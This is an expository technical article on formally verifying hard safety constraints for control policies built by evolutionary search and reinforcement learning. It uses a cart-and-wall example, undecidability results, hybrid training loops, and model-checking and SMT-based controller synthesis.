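# Formal verification of hard safety constraints for control policies produced by evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

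## What it means to prove that a controller obeys a hard safety constraint

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it, such as how hard a car should brake or how much current a motor should draw. Control engineers traditionally derive such rules from equations of motion. Two methods now automate much of this work. Evolutionary search randomly varies a set of candidate controllers, scores them in simulation and builds the next set from the best. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a controller by trial and error to collect more reward, and deep RL uses a neural network as the controller. Both methods optimize a score, but a high score is poor evidence that the controller never does something forbidden. Formal verification aims to provide better evidence by defining a model of the system and the forbidden behaviour exactly, then proving that the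 behaviour cannot occur in the model.

### A cart and a wall

Take a cart on a straight track, at position p (in metres), moving at speed v towards a wall at p = 10. Every 0.5 s the controller picks an acceleration a between −2 m/s² (full brake) and +1 m/s² and holds it until the next decision. Slopes and gusts add an unknown w between −0.1 and +0.1 m/s², constant within each half second. One step of motion is then

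$$p' = p + 0.5\,v + 0.125\,(a+w), \qquad v' = v + 0.5\,(a+w).$$

A negative v means the cart rolls back. Runs start with p between 0 and 1 m and v between 0 and 1 m/s.

The cart, or the pair of equations that models it, is the plant. The pair (p, v) is its state, a is the action and w is the disturbance. A policy maps every state to an action, while a plan is a list of actions fixed before the run begins. The closed loop is the policy and plant running together, with each one's output as the other's input. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) divide the problem the same way in *SMC-ES* and use "scenario" to mean a start state together with a complete sequence of disturbances.

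The difference between a plan and a policy matters for safety because only a policy can react to the cart's current state. Without disturbance, the plan "+1 seven times, −2 three times, −1 once" brings the cart from rest at p = 0 to a halt at 9.25 m. If the cart starts at 0.5 m/s instead, the same plan drives it into the wall during the ninth step. A sensible policy would accelerate at +1 if the cart could still stop short of the wall afterwards, whatever the disturbance, and otherwise brake at −2.

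### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint must hold at every step of every permitted run. Write X₀ for the set of start states, S for the safe set (here, all states with p < 10) and x_t for the state at time t. The constraint is

$$\forall x_0 \in X_0,\ \forall w_0, w_1, \ldots,\ \forall t \ge 0:\quad x_t \in S.$$

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the same formula for plants without disturbances. It stresses that the formula describes the policy and environment together, because a policy whose decisions each look safe can still reach an unsafe state after many steps.

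Most of the literature on "safe RL" aims at something else. It attaches a cost c to undesirable events and limits the average total,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(x_t, a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where d is the limit and γ, at most 1, discounts later costs. This is a soft constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count it among the most popular formulations and offer a mundane reason: the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can fold one into the other with a multiplier.

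Suppose a crash has cost 1, everything else has cost 0, there is no discounting, and the limit d is 0.01. A policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred meets the limit, even though a warehouse with 10,000 cart runs a day would see about a hundred crashes daily. The average cost also doesn't show how violations are distributed across runs. Suppose instead that each decision at which the cart is pressed against the wall has cost 1. A policy that hits the wall in 1 run of 100 and stays there for 40 decisions then has an average cost of 0.4, the same as a policy that touches it for a single decision in 40 runs of 100.

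The probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the two quantities. It is useful only when the limit on the expected number is far below 1. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) cites 25 as a typical limit in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. If each violating step counts as one unit toward that limit, the inequality bounds the probability of a violation by 25, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1.

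Wagner and colleagues' own experiments illustrate this, because they set the limit to zero for all the existing methods they compared. On a task in which a simulated robot has to reach goals among hazards, their algorithm ended with a mean cost of 18 per episode. That is well under 25, yet only 68% of episodes were free of violations. An older method, TRPO-Lagrangian, had a mean cost of 17, with 79% of episodes free of violations. Meeting a limit of exactly zero would in principle rule out violations, since costs are never negative and can average zero only if the probability of a violation is zero. However, none of the methods came near perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

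Several formulations lie in between, and their wording can suggest a stronger guarantee than they give. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) requires the whole trajectory to stay in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ over a finite horizon, and notes that this is not equivalent to an expected-cost limit. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) limits the cost at each step, so a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another, but it still allows some violation during learning. The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees an average-cost limit "with high probability" over the randomness of learning, and a single run may still exceed that limit.

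### Staying safe for ever, and arriving in time

The condition p < 10 is too weak to prove by looking at one state at a time. At p = 7.5 m and v = 3.5 m/s, the cart satisfies it with 2.5 m to spare, but needs 2.9 m to stop even with the most helpful disturbance. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) notes more generally that some safe states lead inevitably to failure. Its method aims to keep the system inside the smaller "viability kernel", the states from which some policy can keep it safe with high probability.

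The standard way to prove "never leave the safe set" is to find an invariant: a set that contains all start states, lies inside the safe set, and that the closed loop cannot leave in one step. For the cart, predict the stopping point under the weakest possible full braking, 1.9 m/s², and take

$$I = \{(p,v) : p + \max(v,0)^2/3.8 < 10\}.$$

Every start state is in I, since the largest predicted stopping point among them is about 1.26 m, and every state in I has p < 10. Whichever action the policy takes from a state in I, the next state is also in I. The policy accelerates only after checking that the next state is in I. If it brakes, a cart moving forward loses speed at 1.9 m/s² or more, so its predicted stopping point cannot move closer to the wall, and a cart rolling backward moves away from the wall. By induction, the cart never touches the wall. The proof needs no simulation, and checking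 a single step is enough to cover all future time. Runtime shields, which check each action before it reaches the plant, can rely on sets of this kind.

The proof must also cover the half second between decisions. If the cart starts at 9.99 m with v = 0.5 m/s and brakes fully without disturbance, it reaches 10.05 m, which is over the limit, and is back at 9.99 m, rolling backwards, by the next decision. A check of the decision instants alone would pass this step, but the set I excludes the starting state.

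The "for ever" claim also assumes that w stays within ±0.1. Eisele and colleagues make no infinite-horizon claims because they model noise as unbounded. Under Gaussian noise, for example, a sufficiently large disturbance will eventually occur.

A policy that always brakes satisfies invariance, so a specification usually adds bounded reachability, which requires the system to reach a goal within n steps. For the cart, let the goal be p ≥ 9 and n = 12. Starting from rest at p = 0 with no disturbance, the policy above reaches 9.125 m after ten steps. This single run does not prove bounded reachability, which, like invariance, must hold for every start and every disturbance.

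Temporal logic is a formal language for writing such requirements down. The cart's full rule is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(p < 10)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{\le 12}\,(p \ge 9),$$

where G means "at all times", F with the subscript means "at some point within the next 12 steps" and ∧ means "and". Marzari and colleagues describe how verification proceeds with linear temporal logic, the most common variant. An algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the rule a run has fulfilled so far, combines it with the model of the closed loop, and looks for a run that breaks the rule. The combined object can be exponentially larger than the original system, which is why richer rules cost so much to check.

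### Soundness, completeness and counterexamples

A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It is sound if every candidate it certifies is safe in the model, and complete if, given enough time, it can certify every safe candidate. A counterexample is a state or run in which the candidate breaks the constraint. For example, the fixed plan above breaks it when started from p = 0, v = 0.5 with no disturbance. Anyone can replay a counterexample in a simulator without trusting the verifier, and a search procedure can add it to the situations that the next candidate must handle safely.

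Many practical verifiers are sound and incomplete because they replace the exact set of reachable states with an over-approximation, a larger set that is easier to compute. In the undisturbed run from rest, the cart passes through (6.125 m, 3.5 m/s) and then (7.625 m, 2.5 m/s), and it can stop in time from both. A verifier that stores only a range for p and a range for v must also include the corner (7.625 m, 3.5 m/s), from which the predicted stopping point is 10.85 m, so it raises an alarm about a state that never occurs. A tighter over-approximation removes the alarm but takes more computation.

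So when an incomplete verifier fails to find a proof, the controller may still obey the constraint, whereas a counterexample shows that it doesn't. The scope of a verifier's guarantee also matters. Most of the entries marked "sound and complete" in Marzari and colleagues' table of tools have those properties for a single evaluation of the policy network, not for the closed loop over time.

### Three strengths of guarantee

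The strongest guarantee is a worst-case guarantee over a set of states. For the cart, this means never crashing from any start in X₀ under any disturbance within ±0.1 m/s², regardless of how likely each start or disturbance is.

A weaker guarantee bounds the probability of a violation at a stated confidence. Curcio and colleagues certify, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that the probability of meeting a scenario that violates the specification is at most ε, and they set both δ and ε to 1%. A cart policy with that certificate might still crash in one run out of a hundred, and the guarantee holds only for runs of the tested length in scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the test scenarios.

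The weakest claim is that no violation occurred in tests. If a policy crashes once in a thousand runs, a hundred test runs will all be clean about 90% of the time. Statistical verification also runs simulations, but it fixes the distribution, the number of runs and the resulting claim. This difference matters in practice. Curcio and colleagues applied their statistical check, with both numbers at 1%, to 25 published pre-trained policies for four simulated walking tasks. The rule was that the robot must stay out of unhealthy states such as a fall, and 19 of the policies failed the check.

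All three kinds of claim are about the model, and real brakes that deliver only 1.5 m/s² would undercut any of them.

### Why no method can handle every case

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm can give the correct answer to every instance in finite time. Curcio and colleagues state that designing a safe policy is undecidable for general nonlinear dynamics with continuous uncertainty. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves undecidability for a checking problem that looks far easier. In that problem, the neural network is fixed, there is one start state and no disturbance, and the plant only copies the controller's output into the next state.

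Schilling and Zimmermann's proof uses a two-counter machine, a very primitive computer with a numbered list of instructions and two counters. It can add one to a counter, subtract one, jump to another line if a counter is zero, or stop. Whether such a machine ever stops is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer the question correctly for every machine. They build a network with three inputs (the current line and the two counters) and three outputs (the same values after one instruction). Six hidden layers and whole-number weights are enough. Since the plant feeds the outputs back as inputs, the closed loop runs the machine, one instruction per decision. The unsafe set is defined as the states where the current line is STOP, so the loop reaches it exactly when the machine stops. No program can therefore decide safety for every such loop, because it would also decide whether every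 two-counter machine stops.

Nonlinear plants with disturbances include this loop as the special case where the disturbance is zero, so verifying them is at least as hard. Continuous uncertainty also creates infinitely many scenarios, so no verifier can simulate them all. For piecewise-linear plants, Schilling and Zimmermann show that a program can eventually find any violation that exists by computing the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If the system is safe, however, the search may run forever.

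This rules out a general-purpose verifier, but not a proof for a particular system, such as the one for the cart. Every practical method gives something up to get an answer.

Some approaches restrict the model to make verification decidable. Digital controllers in physical environments are commonly modeled as *hybrid automata*, which combine discrete modes with continuously changing quantities. *Hybrid Automata for Formal Modeling and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) reviews subclasses for which temporal-logic checking is decidable, such as timed automata, whose only continuous quantities are clocks. Allowing the clocks to pause is enough to lose decidability. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (2012) restates the known result that even simple reachability is undecidable for the resulting stopwatch automata.

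Others restrict the time horizon. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) shows that a time limit makes reachability decidable for rectangular automata, where each quantity changes at a rate within fixed bounds, provided that no rate is negative. If both positive and negative rates are allowed, the problem is undecidable even with a time limit.

A simple controller does not by itself make safety easy to prove. Schilling and Zimmermann report that they could also encode two-counter machines in loops whose controller is a decision tree with tests as simple as x ≤ c. A simple controller helps when its structure supplies an invariant, as the cart's stopping rule does, or when the plant and the horizon are also simple.

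The remaining concession weakens the guarantee itself. A verifier can stay sound but sometimes return no verdict, or it can accept a small, stated probability of violation, as Curcio and colleagues do. Even their algorithm needs a time limit, because its loop of finding counterexamples and repairing the policy might never end.

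## How evolutionary search and deep reinforcement learning are combined, and where safety checks fit

A verifier checks one candidate controller at a time, but a search can produce tens of thousands. How the search works determines how many checks a safety argument needs and whether a check still applies to the controller that is finally deployed.

### One generation of evolutionary search

Suppose the cart's controller is a small neural network that receives position and speed and returns an acceleration. The network's behaviour is determined by a few hundred numbers called weights. A genetic algorithm, the most familiar kind of evolutionary search, starts with a population of networks with random weights. In each generation, it runs every network in simulation for at least one episode (one run from start to finish) and uses the total reward as that network's fitness. Fitter networks are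 more likely to become parents. The algorithm mixes the weights of some parents (crossover), randomly changes the weights of others (mutation) and copies the fittest few networks, called elites, into the next generation unchanged.

*Evolution-Guided Policy Gradient in Reinforcement Learning* (Khadka and Tumer, 2018) used a population of 10 networks and kept between 10% and 30% as elites. Each of the others had a 90% chance of mutation, which changed about a tenth of its weights, mostly by small amounts.

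Evolution strategies keep a single weight vector θ instead. They draw random noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ, score the network at each θ + σεᵢ, and move θ towards the noise that scored well:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where F is the fitness, σ the size of the noise and α the step size. The search throws the n perturbed networks away after scoring them, so each generation leaves one new candidate to verify. A genetic algorithm with a population of 50 can leave almost 50.

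### One policy-gradient update

Fitness reduces a whole episode to one number, whereas policy-gradient methods learn from individual steps. Khadka and Tumer use deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy π. The critic Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the actor. Each step goes into a replay buffer as a record (s, a, r, s′) of state, action, reward and next state.

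An update draws a random batch of T records, 128 in their experiments. For each record it computes a target

$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar Q\big(s', \bar\pi(s')\big)$$

and changes the critic's weights to reduce the average of (y − Q(s, a))². The bars mark slow-moving copies of the two networks, which keep the target from jumping about with every update. The actor's weights θ then move in the direction

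$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_s \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi(s)}\,\nabla_\theta \pi(s).$$

The first factor is the direction to change the action to raise the critic's estimate, and the second shows how each weight affects the action. If the cart is at 8 m doing 2 m/s and the critic's estimate is higher for harder braking, the update shifts the weights towards braking harder in that state. The same weights produce the actions in every other state, so a proof about the old network does not carry over to the new one.

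Evolutionary search and deep reinforcement learning have different weaknesses. Khadka and Tumer tested both on an inverted double pendulum, a pair of linked rods that the controller must balance upright. With a reward at every step, the deep reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG solved the task in under 3,000 episodes and the genetic algorithm in about 22,000. When they gave the whole reward at the end of the episode, DDPG failed entirely, while the genetic algorithm still needed about 22,000 episodes because it uses only the total reward. Their hybrid of the two solved the delayed-reward version within 10,000 episodes.

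Neither calculation contains a hard constraint. A crash enters both as a loss of reward, and enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it.

### Evolving first and refining afterwards

In the sequential form, evolution runs to completion and reinforcement learning starts from the result, which can be a plan, a program or an initial network. If the result is a network, reinforcement learning continues to adjust its weights. A plan or a program needs an intermediate step, such as training a network to imitate it.

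*EVOL* (2026) uses this form outside control, to recommend sequences of learning material to students. For each student, it evolves a population of 60 candidate paths against a simulator, then uses the evolved paths as demonstrations for a separately trained neural policy. The policy replaces the search at deployment because the simulator is unavailable then. An earlier method by Colas and colleagues, which Khadka and Tumer cite, generated diverse samples through evolution and fine-tuned the policy with a policy gradient.

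Imitating a safe plan does not guarantee safety. The earlier plan stops the cart 0.75 m short of the wall when the cart starts from rest and nothing disturbs it. Suppose a network learns to imitate the plan but coasts for one step before braking. The cart is then moving at 3.5 m/s, so it travels another 1.75 m and hits the wall. The network would therefore need its own check, even if a verifier had correctly approved the plan.

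### A population and a gradient learner in one loop

The interleaved form runs both methods at once. Khadka and Tumer call their version evolutionary reinforcement learning (ERL). Comments in the pseudocode below mark where a verifier could be added; the original loop does not include one.

```
create a population of k policies with random weights
create a learner (one extra policy plus a critic)
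create an empty replay buffer

for each generation:
    for each policy in the population:
        run it in simulation and store every step in the buffer
        fitness = average total reward per episode
    keep the e fittest policies unchanged       # CHECK: only the elite
    fill the other k - e places by selection,
        crossover with elites, and mutation     # CHECK: every child

    run the learner's policy with noisy actions
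        and store every step in the buffer
    draw a random batch from the buffer
    update the critic, then the learner's policy

    every few generations:
        copy the learner's policy over the
        weakest policy in the population        # CHECK: after refinement

deploy the fittest policy                       # CHECK: after refinement
at each decision, send its action to the plant  # CHECK: at run time
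```

The reinforcement learner trains on the experience of the whole population, including policies very different from its own. Every 1 to 10 generations, the algorithm copies the learner's weights into the population, where the copied policy survives and reproduces if it performs well and is removed by selection otherwise.

ERL outperformed DDPG on all six simulated movement tasks and PPO, another standard policy-gradient method, on four. It took about 3% longer to run than DDPG. Removing the selection step reduced performance by roughly 80% on the two tasks where Khadka and Tumer tried this.

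In their experiments, the copied learner ranked among the elites 84% of the time on Half-Cheetah, a running task, but selection discarded it 76% of the time on Swimmer. The best policy may therefore come from either the evolutionary population or the learner, depending on the task, so verifying only the learner's output could miss the policy that the engineer deploys.

Selection sometimes removes dangerous behaviour as a side effect. The simulated cheetah runs faster when it leans forward, so gradient updates make it lean further until it falls, and gradient training often fails to recover. The population still contains policies that lean less, and these take over. In two other tasks, falling ends the episode and each step of survival earns a small reward. Pure evolution converged on standing still in these tasks, much like the cart that always brakes, while the hybrid's gradient updates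 eventually moved it past this behaviour.

### Hybrids that favour safer behaviour without proving it

*Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2022) introduces Safety-Oriented Search (SOS), which uses evolution to reduce a separate cost signal while ordinary gradient training maximizes the reward. SOS keeps a buffer of unsafe states that the policy has visited. It periodically makes several copies of the policy, mutates them and tests them. From the copies with at least as much reward as the original and no more cost, it selects the one that breaks a set of written rules least often to replace the original.

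The novelty is the "safe mutation". SOS first draws a random change gᵢ for each weight i, then divides it by a sensitivity ωᵢ, which measures how strongly that weight affects the policy's actions in the recorded unsafe states:

$$\delta_i = \frac{g_i}{\omega_i}, \qquad \omega_i = \text{average of } \left|\frac{\partial\,\text{action}}{\partial\theta_i}\right| \text{ over unsafe states and action components}.$$

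With g = 0.1, a weight with sensitivity 2 changes by 0.05, and a weight with sensitivity 0.05 changes by 2. A lower limit on the sensitivity ω stops the division from producing very large changes. Marchesini (2022), in *Enhancing Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses a population of 10 candidates, 250 unsafe states per calculation, 15 test episodes per candidate and a lower limit of 0.01.

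The name "safe mutations" slightly overstates what the formula does. The noise has no preferred direction, so a mutation is as likely to make the policy brake later as earlier. Dividing by ω mainly keeps the children from behaving wildly, and selection then picks the safer ones. An ablation is consistent with this. With plain Gaussian noise instead of safe mutations, the method ended with less reward and more cost than PPO alone.

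The written rules are statements such as "if a hazard is too close in front, turn or reverse". A formal verifier would over-approximate the range of actions the network can produce across a rule's whole input region. That was too slow for the training loop, so Marchesini and colleagues run the network on 60 sampled inputs and use the smallest and largest outputs as the range. Sampling makes each check more than 73.8 times faster and keeps training on one task to a couple of hours instead of over 48. The estimated share of rule-breaking inputs differed from the formal result by less than 0.5%.

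The shortcut is not sound, however, because a range computed from samples lies inside the true range and can miss an unsafe action. Sampling every value the sensors can report would make the result exact, but one task has 60 inputs, too many for a full grid.

On the Safety Gym tasks, SOS earned about as much reward as unconstrained PPO and committed about as many safety violations as a PPO variant that penalizes them. That variant often learned to stand still or drive in circles. SOS still committed some violations, so these results concern a soft constraint.

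*Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Gavra and van Kampen, 2024) adapted safe mutations to flight control. Its algorithm, SERL, evolves 10 or 50 networks alongside TD3, a more stable successor to DDPG. The controller flies a detailed model of a Cessna Citation II, moving the elevator, ailerons and rudder 100 times a second to follow commanded pitch and roll angles. SERL calculates the mutation sensitivities from moments when the angle of attack reached 11°, close to a stall, or the roll angle reached 60°, close to an unstable spiral.

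With 50 networks, SERL tracked the commands significantly better than TD3 in four of six simulated faults. Its error was 45% lower when the ailerons could move only 1° either way. With a weakened elevator the difference was not significant, and with a jammed rudder TD3 was 6.1% better. The abstract's claim of better tracking in "nine out of ten cases" is therefore generous. The larger population needed five times as many simulated steps to reach a similar reward. These tests measured tracking error and smoothness of control, which do not establish that the aircraft stays within its limits. Gavra and van Kampen state that safe mutation only discourages unsafe exploration and gives the resulting policies no safety guarantee.

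### Formal checks on finished hybrids

Marchesini applied a formal verifier, after training, to hybrid policies that steer a simulated aquatic drone among obstacles. Two hybrids, SGRainbow and GPPO, add evolutionary search to the gradient methods Rainbow and PPO. He wrote three rules, such as "if there is an obstacle near on the left, go straight or turn right", and computed the percentage of each rule's input region in which the network broke the rule.

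| Policy | Obstacle left | Obstacle right | Obstacles both sides | Time for all three checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2.21% | 9.11% | 0.0% | 248 s |
| SGRainbow (hybrid) | 0.0% | 4.75% | 0.1% | 210 s |
| PPO | 0.9% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 183 s |
| GPPO (hybrid) | 1.3% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 10 s |

He concludes that the hybrids break every rule less often, but his figures support this in only four of the six comparisons. The more useful result for verification is that GPPO's networks took about a twentieth as long to check as PPO's. He attributes this to larger differences between the networks' output values, which let the verifier settle a region with fewer subdivisions.

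None of the four methods produced networks that obeyed all three rules everywhere. High task success did not guarantee safety. SGRainbow models from one random starting point broke one of the rules on 9.3% of inputs, while those from another never broke it, though all were among the most successful models. The rules also apply only to single decisions, not to whole runs.

### Hybrids since 2025

Recent hybrids have taken other directions. *Evolutionary Policy Optimization* (2025) evolves a population of policies and trains a master policy on their combined experience, reweighting the data because other policies collected it. Its stated aims are to use experience efficiently and keep updates stable.

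In *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a policy to assign transport tasks to factory vehicles while keeping delays below a limit. Despite its name, the method is an evolution strategy without a separate gradient-based learner. It ranks perturbed policies by both reward and constraint violation. The trained policies met the limit in tests on eight training and eight unseen problems, but the limit applies to the expected delay, which makes it a soft constraint.

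Work that verifies evolved policies tends to omit gradient refinement. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) uses an evolution strategy to search for very small networks, focusing on the scenarios with the worst rewards and violations, and then tests the resulting candidate statistically. SMC-ES, by Curcio and colleagues, also combines an evolution strategy with a statistical check.

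### Four places for a check, and what they cost

For example, a search with 50 candidates per generation produces 50,000 candidates over 1,000 generations. A simple symbolic check might take 1 ms per candidate, and a difficult proof about a neural network might take 10 minutes. Checking every candidate on one processor would take the following total times.

| When the verifier runs | Number of checks | At 1 ms each | At 10 min each |
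|---|---|---|---|
| On every child | 50,000 | 50 s | 347 days |
| On one elite per generation | 1,000 | 1 s | 7 days |
| Once, after refinement | 1 | 1 ms | 10 min |
| At run time | 1 per decision | fits a 10 ms decision interval | far too slow |

The checks are independent, so a thousand processors would cut the 347 days to a little over eight hours. Marchesini's measurements lie between the two extremes, with 50,000 checks taking about 6 days at GPPO's speed and 106 days at PPO's.

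Checking every child keeps unsafe candidates from becoming parents. This works well for short plans and simple rules, but it can stall the search. If nearly all the random networks in the first generation fail, a pass-or-fail result gives selection no basis for choosing among the failures. An incomplete verifier makes this worse by rejecting some safe candidates. A graded score, such as the share of inputs on which a network breaks a rule, can still rank the candidates that fail. In the interleaved loop, the timing of rejection also matters. If the verifier discards a child before its simulated run, the critic can't learn which actions to avoid from that child's crashes, which are harmless in simulation.

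Checking only the elite takes less computation because simulation has already eliminated most candidates. Elites that survive several generations keep their weights, so the verifier can reuse its earlier result. SOS similarly applies its estimated check only to candidates that already match the current policy on reward and cost. Unchecked members of the population may still be unsafe, and their descendants can become elites, so each new elite needs its own check.

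Neither kind of check covers a policy that reinforcement learning later changes, so the final check must examine the exact weights that will run. This check adds little work if the policy passes. If the policy fails, the whole training run may have produced nothing usable, although a counterexample can guide another round.

A run-time check examines one proposed action in the current state, whichever method produced the policy, but it must finish before the next decision. Marchesini proposes storing the input regions in which the drone's network breaks a rule and checking each new input against them. This lookup always took less than 0.09 s, and the drone makes a decision every 0.1 s, so the check would finish in time only if communication and other computation added almost no delay.

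Most published work verifies a single stage. Curcio and colleagues and *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* check policies produced by evolution. The methods that Marzari and colleagues survey take a trained policy, regardless of how it was trained, and return a counterexample, a guarantee about reachable states or a map of unsafe regions. Marchesini's drone study comes closest to verifying a hybrid of evolution and reinforcement learning, but it checks single decisions of the finished network. A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no work that verifies a controller both after evolution and after gradient refinement.

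## Checking evolved plans and rule-based controllers with symbolic verifiers

Verification takes the least computation when the candidate is a small discrete object, such as a plan, a state machine or a short formula, because the verifier can reason about the candidate's definition without simulating it. *How to Evolve Safe Control Strategies* (Greenwood and Song, 2002) proposed this approach for spacecraft. A probe that suffers a fault or meets conditions its designers didn't foresee may need a new control strategy before instructions can arrive from Earth. Evolution could produce one on board, but often candidates can only be scored by running them on the real hardware, where a bad one could do serious damage.

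The proposed solution puts a safety check between the search and the hardware. The search evolves finite state machines, which are lists of modes with rules for which mode comes next. A model checker, a program that explores every state of a machine, tests each machine against a safety property written in temporal logic. The search discards the machines that fail, and the spacecraft tries out the rest to measure their fitness. The two-page paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

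### Searching backwards from the error

The check starts from the error states and works backwards. Write Pre(Y) for the set of states with at least one transition into Y. Then

$$Y_0 = \text{the error states}, \qquad Y_{i+1} = \mathrm{Pre}(Y_i) \cup Y_i.$$

Each round adds the states that can reach an error in one more step. The machine is finite, so eventually a round adds nothing and the search stops. The controller is safe if the final set contains no initial state.

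Suppose a state machine controls the heater of a fuel tank. It starts in Idle, moves to Heat when the tank is cold, from Heat to Vent when the pressure is high, and from Vent back to Idle. The error state is Overpressure, whose only transition leads to Vent. A mutation then replaces the transition from Heat to Vent with one from Heat to Overpressure.

| Set | Original machine | After the mutation |
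|---|---|---|
| Y₀ | Overpressure | Overpressure |
| Y₁ | Overpressure | Overpressure, Heat |
| Y₂ | (search has stopped) | Overpressure, Heat, Idle |
| Y₃ | (search has stopped) | all four states |

No state leads to Overpressure in the original machine, so the search stops after one round and the machine passes. In the mutated machine, Idle joins the set in the second round because Idle leads to Heat and Heat leads to Overpressure. Idle is the initial state, so this machine fails.

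Pre includes a transition whichever sensor reading triggers it, so the check covers every possible sequence of readings. Its running time grows linearly with the size of the machine and the length of the formula. Greenwood and Song note that model checkers had already handled systems of hundreds of thousands of states, and that control strategies tend to be orders of magnitude smaller. Checking every child is therefore practical here, unlike with neural networks.

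A model checker can also return the path Idle, Heat, Overpressure as a counterexample. Greenwood and Song ignore it because they only want to know whether to discard the candidate, but later methods use such counterexamples to guide the search.

### The state machine describes the controller, not the spacecraft

Greenwood and Song acknowledge that model checking cannot guarantee safety if the model omits details of the physical system. They argue that their method avoids this problem because the evolved machine contains every aspect of the control strategy: "No details are abstracted out".

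That is true of the controller, but a tank bursts because of its pressure, which the state machine does not model. Suppose a mutation raises the controller's venting threshold from 8 to 12 bar in a tank that bursts at 10 bar. The state graph is unchanged, so backward reachability again finds the machine safe.

The remedy is to add a model of the tank and search the combined states of the tank and controller. In a simple model, the pressure is Low, High or Burst. It rises one level per step in Heat and falls one level per step in Vent. If the controller receives the High reading immediately, it switches to Vent and the tank does not burst. If the same controller receives the reading one step late, it stays in Heat for one more step and the tank bursts.

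Three pressure levels are an abstraction of the kind that Greenwood and Song wanted to avoid. An abstraction can still support a guarantee if it over-approximates what the tank can do, but ensuring this requires knowing how fast the damaged tank can heat up, and Greenwood and Song designed their method for conditions that nobody anticipated. Their check guarantees only that the controller never enters a forbidden mode or sequence of modes. This is useful for rules such as "never open both valves", provided that the hardware carries out the commands.

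### A solver as the judge of evolved formulas

Genetic programming evolves whole programs or formulas rather than the numbers inside a fixed structure. In *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, Katz and Peled (2014) combined it with model checking to write sequential and concurrent programs. They warned that the search may never converge on a program with all the required properties. Plants with continuous quantities such as speed have infinitely many states, so they need a different verifier.

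Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which determines whether any values of a formula's variables make it true. Their controllers are short formulas stored as trees. Crossover swaps branches between two trees, mutation replaces a branch with a random one, and a grammar restricts which branches may appear where. A separate optimizer tunes the constants in each generation. An earlier version, *Formal Synthesis of Analytic Controllers for Sampled-Data Systems via Genetic Programming* (2018), applied the approach to controllers that update their output only at fixed intervals.

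The search evolves a certificate alongside each controller, so that the proof reduces to inequalities over sets of states. Each simple condition has the form

$$\forall x \in X:\quad f(x) \le 0.$$

To prove that f(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in X, the solver looks for an x in X with f(x) > 0. Any such x is a counterexample, and if none exists, the condition holds for all of the infinitely many states in X.

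To rank candidates that fail, Verdier and Mazo also test each condition on a finite list of sample states x₁, …, x_p. They compute

$$e(x) = \max(f(x), 0), \qquad F_{\text{samp}} = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert (e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_p)) \rVert}.$$

The sample fitness F_samp is 1 if the condition holds at every sample and falls towards 0 as the violations grow. The solver's result adds a second term, which is 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise. The total reaches its maximum only when the solver has proved every condition.

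The cart from the first section shows how counterexamples enter the fitness. Let X be I, the set of states from which the cart can still stop in time. Let f be the predicted stopping point after one more step under the strongest forward gust, minus 10 m. One candidate accelerates the cart at +1 m/s² until it reaches 7.5 m, then brakes fully. It passes at the sample states (0 m, 0 m/s), (4 m, 2 m/s) and (8 m, 1 m/s), so its sample fitness is 1.

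The algorithm calls the solver only at this point, and the solver might return the state (7 m, 3 m/s). Accelerating there moves the predicted stopping point to 11.95 m, an error of 1.95. The algorithm adds this state to the samples, and the candidate's sample fitness drops to 1/(1 + 1.95) = 0.34. Another candidate, which brakes from 6 m onwards, passes all four samples, but the solver then finds a counterexample at (5.9 m, 3.5 m/s). Any rule that accelerates based on position alone will fail in some state, so the growing list of samples favours rules that also use the speed.

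This arrangement also saves computation, because the solver examines only candidates that pass every stored test, and each counterexample helps the algorithm reject later candidates without running the solver.

The solver, dReal, handles nonlinear functions such as sines, for which no algorithm can decide every case. It therefore reports either that the condition has no violation, or that one exists when the test for violations is loosened by a small amount δ. The first answer is reliable, but the second may be a false alarm. Verdier and Mazo make the sample tests stricter by a margin of at least δ, so the search favours candidates that aren't borderline.

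The method is not complete, because the search can run out of generations even when a solution exists. The choice of grammar also matters a lot. The five continuous systems among the benchmarks, which include a pendulum and a pendulum on a cart, have only two or three state variables each.

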